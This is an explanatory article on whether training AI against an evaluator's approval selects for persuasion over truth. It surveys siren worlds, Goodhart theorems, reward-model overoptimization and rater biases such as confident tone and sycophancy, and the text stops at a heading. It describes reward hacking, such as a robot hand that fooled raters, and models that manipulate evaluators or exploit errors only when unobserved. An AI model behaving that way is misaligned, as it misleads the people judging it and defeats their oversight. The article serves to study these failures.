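# Does optimizing against an evaluator select for persuasion over truth?

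## What is the argument, and who first made it?

Developers train many AI systems, including today's chatbots, partly by rewarding outputs that an evaluator approves of. The evaluator is the human or AI system whose verdict decides which outputs earn the reward. For example, a person compares two answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. Training is approval-based when the reward is the evaluator's approval rather than a check against the facts. Chess programs can instead learn from wins and losses, which the rules of the game settle without anyone's judgment.

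Evaluators make mistakes, so the answers they approve of are not always true. AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2014 that approval-based training favours whatever convinces the evaluator, true or not. They argue that training harder makes this worse, until the output with the highest reward is one that manipulates the evaluator. If they are right, the problem is worst on questions people cannot check for themselves, which are the ones where they most want help.

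### How approval becomes a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning a system tries things, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. That works when someone can write the reward down, and often nobody can: a backflip is easy to recognize and hard to specify. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a way round this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three processes run side by side in their method:

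- The policy, the neural network that picks the actions, acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better (or that they tie, or that no comparison is possible).
- A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Its predictions serve as the reward in the first process.

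The reward model gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. A high R means only that a rater would probably pick the clip, because the formula has no term for whether the robot did the task.

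The reward model saves human labour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. So the policy's reward is a prediction of the evaluator's approval, and the evaluator judges its behaviour only occasionally.

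With language models, pieces of text replace the clips. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system does the rating. In best-of-n, the crudest variant, the developer draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, with no further training. Optimization pressure is how hard the process selects or trains outputs to score well with the evaluator. It is easiest to see in best-of-n, where a developer raises it by raising n. In RLHF, a developer raises it by training longer against the reward model.

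### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The evaluator sees only what an output looks like, and not the facts that would make it true or good.
2. Some false outputs look better to the evaluator than true ones.
3. Training rewards looks.
4. More optimization pressure finds more of the false outputs that look good.

Its limiting claim is that under enough pressure the best-rewarded output is a manipulative one.

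Premises 1 and 3 are close to descriptions of the method. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) apply premise 3 to conduct as well as claims, arguing that human feedback rewards a model for *appearing* harmless and ethical. Premise 2 is hard to deny as stated, since a single persuasive falsehood would make it true. People can dispute how common such falsehoods are and whether the evaluator could have help in spotting them. Debate, proposed in 2018, is meant to provide such help by having a second AI system attack the first one's answer in front of a judge.

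The argument depends more on premise 4. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make the general case for it in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind review of cases where an AI agent meets the letter of its objective but misses the purpose. They argue that when the specified task differs even slightly from the intended one, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution far from what the designer wanted. A poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to the designer's intent.

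A hypothetical example illustrates the same point for best-of-n. If one output in a thousand is a falsehood that the evaluator prefers to any honest answer, best-of-n will select such a falsehood whenever at least one is drawn. The chance of that is 0.4% with 4 outputs, 63% with 1,000, and above 99.99% with 10,000.

The example also assumes that some falsehoods beat *every* honest answer, which the four premises don't establish. Under premise 2, falsehoods need only beat some honest answers. If the output the evaluator ranks highest is true, such as a proof whose every line it can check, then more search ends at the truth and the limiting claim fails. The limiting claim therefore needs a further assumption about the top of the evaluator's ranking. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed, particularly whether they are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors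 far more common than under a bell curve.

### A hand that seemed to hold a ball

The usual example comes from the 2017 work. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. The policy ended up placing the hand between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp on screen, so the raters rewarded it, although the hand was holding nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, attributes the mistake to raters seeing the scene from a single perspective. It adds that machine evaluators can be exploited too, so RLAIF does not obviously avoid the problem.

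The case fits the premises with one amendment. A false output can win without being the most convincing one possible, if it is convincing enough and the search finds it first. Hovering in the line of sight probably looked only about as good as a perfect grasp, but it is presumably a lot easier to learn.

Fresh human judgments can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people would say. Ngo and colleagues note that language models trained with RLHF frequently exploit these errors, producing text that scores very highly under the reward model but that human raters score badly. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting new judgments throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In the robot hand example, however, the raters themselves wrongly believed that the hand had grasped the ball. More ratings based on the same camera view would have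 repeated the mistake, and a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have kept rewarding it.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for raters to judge depth. It is debatable how much the episode proves, since it is one anecdote from a toy task and the repair was simple once somebody had noticed the problem. Ngo and colleagues are more pessimistic about repairs in general. They argue that developers who penalize the misbehaviour they catch will find it hard to tell whether later policies behave better or just misbehave more subtly. The hand example can't settle whether they are right, because anyone who looks from the side can see that the hand is empty, and there is no equally easy way to check a long report or a piece of complicated code.

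### Persuasion without intent

The argument doesn't require that the hand intended to fool its raters, although OpenAI's description of policies that "trick the evaluators" suggests such intent.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes by communicating with them, including by showing them good evidence. Deception is leading someone into a false belief, and in everyday use the word implies doing so on purpose. Manipulation is changing someone's judgment by means that work whether or not the claim is true, typically by exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. The three overlap, but manipulation doesn't require deception, since flattery can talk a person into a true belief. Manipulation doesn't require a claim either. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying users and could earn high reward either by giving useful directions or by nudging people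 towards destinations that are easier to reach.

None of the four premises involves intent. This is clearest in best-of-n sampling, where the model doesn't change. It produces several answers, some true and some false, and the evaluator, following their own preferences, picks the misleading one. No part of the model needs to represent the evaluator, let alone intend to mislead them. Training applies the same selection to the model itself, so habits of phrasing that earned approval become more common, whatever the reason for the approval.

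Ngo and colleagues also worry about something closer to intent. A model with enough situational awareness (knowing that it is a model in training and how its supervisors will react) could behave as intended most of the time and exploit errors only where it predicts that nobody will notice. That would make the problem much harder. But this is an extra hypothesis, and someone who rejects it still has to answer the four premises.

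### Armstrong, Christiano and Yudkowsky

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in 2014, three years before the robot hand example. His post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an imaginary procedure in which people inspect possible future worlds, and the world they approve comes about. A siren world is one that a hostile AI has designed to look irresistible while hiding terrible features. Armstrong then argues that if such worlds are possible, an unconstrained search through all possible worlds will run into them even without a hostile designer.

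Armstrong also describes "marketing worlds", which are less sinister and, he thinks, more common at the top. A marketing world hides no evil, and it scores extremely well on whatever criteria the inspectors apply because everything in it serves that score. Armstrong claims that such worlds will occupy the top of any ranking by inspection, and that really good worlds mostly won't. He illustrates this with a contest between two superintelligences. One has a population of independently happy people whom it does not aggressively compel, and the other runs human-like puppets that it can make appear to feel anything. If an outside observer scores both on a scale known in advance, the superintelligence with the puppets is more likely to win.

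This supplies the assumption that the premises lack. It is only as strong as the idea that seeming good and being good compete for the same effort, which is plausible for puppets but much less plausible for a proof.

Armstrong hedged the claim more than later retellings might suggest. He granted that good worlds could well outnumber siren worlds, since concealment takes resources. He was objecting to over-optimization, and thought that a world picked at random from those people would call "pretty cool" would probably turn out fine, because marketing worlds are rare. A search through a thousand random worlds would almost certainly miss the marketing worlds, but it would miss the good ones too. He guessed that finding the good ones would take a search through at least a trillion worlds. He doubted that adding more checks would help, because if a world has to look good in a summary, pass an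 automated test and satisfy a human inspector, the search will favour whatever does all three.

A commenter suggested that this was just overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the noise in its data. Someone replied in the thread that the search fits the wrong target, people's approval of a choice rather than its quality. The difference matters in practice because more data helps reduce overfitting but doesn't correct a wrong target.

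Armstrong named an earlier proposal of Christiano's as the inspiration for siren worlds, and Christiano returned to the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019), using a voter called Bob as his example instead of imaginary worlds. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the society he wants, can't use trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano describes the contrast as "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", and he thanks Wei Dai, a computer scientist, for making the example crisp.

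Christiano claims that easily measured goals are already much easier to pursue than others, and that machine learning will widen the gap by trying a huge number of strategies. This claim is weaker than Armstrong's and therefore easier to defend. It allows that AI systems might get better at helping people find the truth, just more slowly than they get better at persuading, and it leaves open how much of the persuasion will be false. Christiano also expected people to keep up for a while by recognizing the failures and improving their measures, until the system became too complex for human reasoning to manage. He wrote that none of the concerns in the post were novel.

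Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added that raters' mistakes are systematic. Item 20 of his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, reads in part: "Human raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors average out over many judgments, but systematic errors remain. If raters reliably favour confident answers, for example, a reward model that predicts their ratings more accurately will reproduce that preference more closely and give confident answers higher scores. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment and not about the optimizer, so a better learning algorithm won't remove it.

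He concludes that perfectly learning and maximizing the rewards that human operators assign would kill them. That conclusion relies on the rest of his list, which is about systems far more capable than their operators. According to item 18, for instance, such a system could also secure high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing its operators. The point about raters requires only that people err in the same direction often enough for a reward model to learn the pattern.

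## When does selecting for approval select for the evaluator's mistakes?

Yudkowsky's claim that raters err systematically leaves open how large their errors get, and whether they overrate good answers or bad ones. A simple model makes both questions precise. Write an evaluator's approval of an output as a sum:

U = V + X

V is the output's true value and X is the evaluator's error, which is positive when the evaluator overrates the output. A high V and a high X both raise the evaluator's score, U, so picking the output with the highest U tends to select for both. How much it selects for each depends on how value and error are distributed.

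### The best of a thousand

Suppose best-of-n selects from 1,000 answers whose true values follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Suppose also that the evaluator's error is independent of true value, so knowing how good an answer is gives no hint of how far the evaluator misjudges it. An evaluator who made no mistakes would pick the best answer, whose value would average about 3.24, the average for the largest of 1,000 draws from this distribution.

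Now give the evaluator normally distributed errors with the same spread as value. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, and the winner's approval averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that divides this total. When both parts are normal with mean zero, it reads:

expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

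The two variances are equal here, so the winner's approval is half value and half error. If the errors are three times as spread out as value, their variance is nine times as large. The winner's approval rises to about 10.3, but only a tenth of that is value.

Both of these evaluators have bell-curve errors, which are almost never extreme. Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve near the centre, with half of all errors within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the standard normal. But large errors are much more common, because the chance of an error above x falls only as about 1/(2x²) for large x. The largest of 1,000 such errors has a median of about 27.

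| Evaluator's error | Winner's approval | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Normal, same spread as value | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Normal, three times the spread | 10.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | about 27 (median) | 0.1 | about 27 (median) |

(The other figures are rounded averages.)

The evaluator with heavy-tailed errors is more accurate on a typical answer than the one with widely spread normal errors, with a median absolute error of 0.8 against 2.0. Yet the answer it scores highest is far worse. An evaluator's accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it works when used to select the best one.

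Raising n widens the difference. With a million answers, the winner's true value rises to 3.4 when the normal errors have the same spread as value, and to 1.5 when they have three times the spread. With heavy-tailed errors, choosing between two answers helps, but the gain nearly disappears as n grows. The winner's true value averages about 0.3 for the better of two answers, 0.1 for the best of a thousand and less than 0.01 for the best of a million.

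### Why heavy-tailed errors win

Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), state a theorem that covers this pattern. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. They treat optimization as a rising bar: keep only outputs whose approval is at least t, and let t grow. The theorem has three conditions:

- V and X are independent.
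- X is heavy-tailed. Formally, the chance that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than exponential decay at any rate. (The theorem needs a slightly stronger property, called subexponentiality.)
- V has a thinner tail than X by more than a linear factor, so that the ratio P(X > t) / P(V > t) grows faster than t.

Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so outputs that clear an extremely high bar are on average about as good as outputs picked at random. Thomas and Kwa also state a converse. If value has no ceiling and the error's tail is thinner than exponential, as it is for a bell curve or any bounded error, the expected value of the outputs that clear the bar grows without limit as the bar rises.

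The outcome depends on how improbable each extra unit of value or error is. Among draws from a normal distribution that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are above 5. Each further unit is harder to reach than the last, so a high total most likely combines a fair amount of value with a fair amount of error. If the error has a heavy tail, further units of error become easier to reach, and the most likely source of a high total is one enormous error on an answer of ordinary quality.

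Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this intuition into a proof. Among the outputs that clear the bar, each value v counts in proportion to how common it was to begin with, times the chance that the error supplies the rest, P(X > t − v). They divide the possible values into four ranges:

- Very negative values contribute almost nothing, because they are rare and need an even larger error to compensate.
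- Ordinary values, near zero, make up nearly all the survivors. The error's tail is so flat around t that P(X > t − v) is almost the same for all of them, so the bar barely favours the better ones.
- Middling values need a middling error too, and that combination is less likely than one extreme error.
- Values close to t could clear the bar almost unaided, but the thin tail of V makes them much rarer than errors of that size.

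Only the ordinary values matter in the limit, and they keep the average they started with.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic", since the result is only as bad as not optimizing at all. The objection is fair, because selecting for approval can't push expected value below the average as long as value and error are independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Thomas and Kwa's theorem gives the weak form, while Armstrong's siren worlds are an example of the strong one. But "useless" understates the problem for anyone relying on the verdict, because the evaluator with heavy-tailed errors rates the winning answer at 27 when it is worth about as much as any other.

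### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers who use RLHF commonly add a brake. They penalize the trained model for drifting away from the model it started as, on the theory that the reward model is most reliable for outputs like those it learned from. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the starting model produces output x, and P(x) is the same probability for the trained model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model almost never would. Training maximizes expected approval minus β times the divergence, so a larger β penalizes divergence more heavily. With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, and best-of-1,000 sampling produces a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

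Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting divergence can fail completely when approval is heavy-tailed. However high the target for average approval and however small the limit on divergence, some model beats the target while staying below the limit. Their proof constructs such a model by moving a small probability, c/t, onto outputs with approval above t, which adds at least about c to the average. This increases divergence by roughly (c/t) × log(1 / P(approval > t)). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the increase in divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

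If approval follows a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, pushing one output in 100,000 above an approval of a million raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0002 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal by 10 takes 50 nats. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence close to zero also keeps the model's average value close to where it started, so nearly all the extra approval is error.

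If value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper bound, then relaxing the penalty lets the optimal model's true value grow without limit.

The negative result shows that bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the numerical example, the starting model would write one of the million-point outputs about once in two trillion attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost certainly never find one by chance. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure.

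They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on generated text both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an algorithm that searches for token strings with high reward. A model that used the best string this search found 1% of the time would diverge a long way from the chat model (13.35 nats) and gain only a little average reward (less than 0.03).

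So the measurements are evidence against this particular failure, at least for those two reward models. But Kwa and colleagues measured total reward and inferred from it that the error is light-tailed too. They also tested software that imitates raters. They didn't measure the tail of people's own errors, which would require ground truth on the very answers that are best at fooling people.

### True reward rises, then falls

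In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that over-optimization was harmful, although it should be harmless when errors are light-tailed and independent. Their experiment became the standard one on the subject. They needed a "true" reward they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the one this model scored higher as the better of each pair. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored the results.

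The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the true reward:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also helped.

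A model that simply adds independent normal noise to value can't produce such a decline, as Gao and colleagues point out. They turn to four types of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish:

- Regressional: selection picks up noise along with value, as in the best-of-1,000 example.
- Extremal: a relationship that held among ordinary outputs breaks down among extreme ones.
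- Causal: the measure tracks something that merely accompanies quality, so increasing it doesn't increase quality.
- Adversarial: the system being measured actively manipulates the measure.

They attribute most of the decline to the extremal type. For example, if longer answers are better across the training data, a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and it still does so when answers have become far too long.

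The experiment is limited as evidence about persuasion because it defines the large reward model's scores as the truth, so the decline reflects a gap between an evaluator and its imitation. Gao and colleagues say that they don't capture the further gap between what labellers choose and what people want, and they cite the robot hand as an example. The small reward model could stand for a fallible human and the large one for the facts, but whether human judgment breaks down in the same way would have to be tested separately.

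Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as persisting across RLHF, those direct methods, and selection among finished outputs.

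Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Once K exceeds log M, the feedback has no more information about people's preferences to guide further optimization, which risks over-optimizing. The gain also grows slowly with feedback. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

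They tested how peak reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The data therefore barely distinguish √log M from log M. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people. Their simulated labels contained at most random mistakes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an answer reliably fools its judge.

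### When good answers and overrated answers differ

Kwa and colleagues suggest that their theory and Gao's curves are compatible if value and error are not independent. They give the example of an evaluator who is right on average about answers of every quality. Value is standard normal. The evaluator's errors are normal with mean zero for answers with a value between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on other answers. The highest approval goes to mediocre answers that the evaluator happens to overrate, because it never overrates excellent ones. Even without heavy-tailed errors, the winners' value levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but with these distributions it works out at 1.)

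Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat dependence between value and error more generally. When the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, an output that scores above a high threshold m has an expected value of about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). They focus on the case where value varies more than error, in which a + c is always positive, so raising m always raises the expected value.

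The same formula gives a different result when error varies more than value. For the evaluator whose errors are three times as spread out as value, a correlation of −0.5 between error and value means that worse answers tend to get more flattering errors. Best-of-1,000 then picks a winner with approval of about 8.6 and a true value of about −0.6, which is worse than picking at random, and drawing more answers lowers the winner's value further. With a correlation of +0.5, the winner's value is about 2.2, more than double what it would be with independent errors.

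Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go mostly to low-value outputs. Selection then drives value to its minimum and, oddly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Which outputs get the large errors can therefore matter as much as how extreme the errors are.

In these terms, Armstrong's claim about marketing worlds assumes a negative correlation. Thomas and Kwa expect some dependence in practice, since ambitious plans have more varied consequences and are harder to assess. But they note that really good plans may sometimes be easier to check. The sign of the correlation probably varies with the kind of question.

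### Stopping short of the limit

Both theorems describe what happens as optimization grows without limit. Training always stops at some point, so it matters how early the problem starts. In the heavy-tailed example, best-of-1,000 already wastes nearly all the selection, whereas with bell-curve errors selection still works with a million answers.

Errors may also be bounded. If people rate answers from 1 to 10, nobody can overrate an answer by more than 9 points. The heavy-tailed theorem then doesn't apply, but choosing the highest-rated answers can still select for mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 deserves a 10 and gets it, while one in 1,000 gets a 10 by mistake. Ten out of every eleven top marks are then mistakes, and generating more answers doesn't change that proportion.

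The obvious remedy for a curve that rises and then falls is to stop early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping. True reward leveled off earlier, but the model achieved no more of it at a given divergence. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that under best-of-n, with some technical assumptions, true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true reward can therefore find the peak and stop there, or soften the selection so that the highest-scoring answer is the most likely choice but not a certain one. In tests with small Pythia models, both methods reached the peak.

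The method depends on being able to measure true reward. Khalaf and colleagues calibrate it on examples with known true scores, which they suggest could come from a stronger evaluator that takes more resources to run. This works when the everyday evaluator is a stand-in for a better one. If it is already the best available, its scores keep rising after true reward peaks, so they can't be used to decide when to stop.

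Quantilization, which AISafety.info's *What is Goodhart's law?* lists among milder forms of optimization, requires no such measurement. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of what the starting model would produce, say the top 1%, instead of taking the highest-scoring output. Any given output becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a disastrous answer that the evaluator scores above all others once in a million attempts. A 1% quantilizer would return such an answer at most once in 10,000 attempts, while best-of-n with a large enough n would return one nearly every time.

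This protection lowers the average value obtained when the evaluator is good. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with the same spread as the true values, a 1% quantilizer gets an average value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for best-of-1,000. With the heavy-tailed evaluator, the quantilizer's average is higher than that of best-of-1,000 but still low, at about 0.3 compared with 0.1.

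### Finding errors on purpose

All these calculations assume that selection finds the evaluator's errors by chance. But an answer that would turn up once in two trillion random attempts may be easy to write for a model that can predict which arguments will persuade the evaluator. This is the adversarial type of failure. Gao and colleagues say that their models weren't powerful enough to attempt it, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are.

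*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which an agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed, imperfect reward based on outcomes. The paper gives a lower bound on how many bits of information the reward must contain about what the designer wants if the result is to stay above a safety threshold. The bound is a measure of how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach, so the reward has to rank a great many of them correctly.

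For instance, the bound is about 2.3 million bits if the safety threshold is 0.5, an agent maximizing an arbitrary reward would score about 0.01, and p is one in a million. A human comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids terrible outcomes and produces good ones. This supports the case for mild optimization.

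The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, which is far too pessimistic for human values. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes. This usually shrinks the bound by an amount that depends on the size of the groups, which nobody knows for real systems.

Some evidence contradicts the idea that more capable models exploit their judges faster. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between apparent and true reward. But they tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues deliberately searched for high-reward strings and also found nothing dramatic, but their search algorithm only swapped tokens to raise a score, so it was much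 less capable than a system that understands its reader.

The guarantee behind quantilization is also weaker for more capable models. The 1/q bound is relative to the starting model, so it protects well only if that model rarely produces manipulative answers. If the model has learned what persuades people and one in a hundred of its answers is manipulative, every answer in the top 1% could be manipulative without violating the bound.

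## Which errors of judgment can an output exploit?

Collecting more ratings mostly removes the effect of raters' random errors. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of picking the worse of two answers, a majority of 101 raters picks it only about 2% of the time. But suppose the worse answer sounds more confident, which raises each rater's chance of picking it to 60%. The majority then picks it about 98% of the time, and the extra ratings make the wrong verdict look more certain.

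Most of the biases below probably start as sensible shortcuts. Someone who sounds sure of a fact is more likely to know it than someone who hesitates, and writing a long explanation usually takes some knowledge. But a model can sound sure or write at length without being right, so these shortcuts become less reliable once training rewards confidence and length.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to write in different styles. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a sample.

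| Style the model was told to use | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Checking takes more effort than noticing tone, which is immediately obvious, and Hosking and colleagues suspect that a first impression of quality influences the more specific judgments.

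The researchers' figures come from 300 outputs, about 60 in each of five styles, which is too few to be confident that authoritative outputs contained more errors than ordinary ones. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers missed far more errors in authoritative outputs than in cautious ones. The error rate they found was 22 points below the researchers' for authoritative outputs and 5 points below for cautious ones.

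Checking whether raters agree might not reveal this problem. In an earlier round of the same study, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which outputs had factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and then estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They varied the explanation's length. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. A third version, of about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

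People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they probably treated the length of an explanation as a sign of its quality.

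Length also affects ordinary preference votes. On the platform described in *SciArena* (2025), where people compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature, length had a weight of 0.141 in predicting votes. The weight was 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a general site where users vote between two models' answers. We can't tell from votes alone how much of this is bias, since longer answers may also be better.

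### Agreement with the rater's views

A person who holds a false belief would not notice the error in an answer that matches it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for answers that agree with the person in data that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features.

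Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though it wasn't always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the reward formula that Christiano and colleagues used, winning 56% of the time instead of 50% corresponds to only 0.24 in extra reward, but a model could gain it whenever a user reveals an opinion.

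However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this when reexamining Anthropic's data and two other datasets. They used an AI grader to label how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

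Much of the preference for agreeable answers was for agreement with valid claims. In Anthropic's data, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was only 3.4 points there, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So the bias seems to depend heavily on who is rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even agreement with valid claims could teach a model that agreeing in general earns reward.

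### Fluency and repetition

Familiar statements are easier to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had college students rate 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students judged repeated statements more likely to be true than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most later studies don't test whether repetition increases belief specifically or just makes people view a statement more favourably in general, but either effect could make people more likely to approve of a model's output.

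These experiments used plain statements, and the evidence on AI output is thinner. Obvious repetition within one answer backfires. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer outputs only until the outputs became repetitive. Tone also affected judgments of repetition. In authoritative outputs, crowdworkers reported repetition 1.2% of the time, while the researchers found it 10.5% of the time.

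### Citations

Few readers open every source an answer cites, so a citation can add credibility even if it doesn't support the claim. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on AI systems that search the web, found that irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Other raters have been more careful with citations. Users of *SciArena* preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalize answers whose inline citations don't match the reference list, though a reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source.

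### Trusting a model that is usually right

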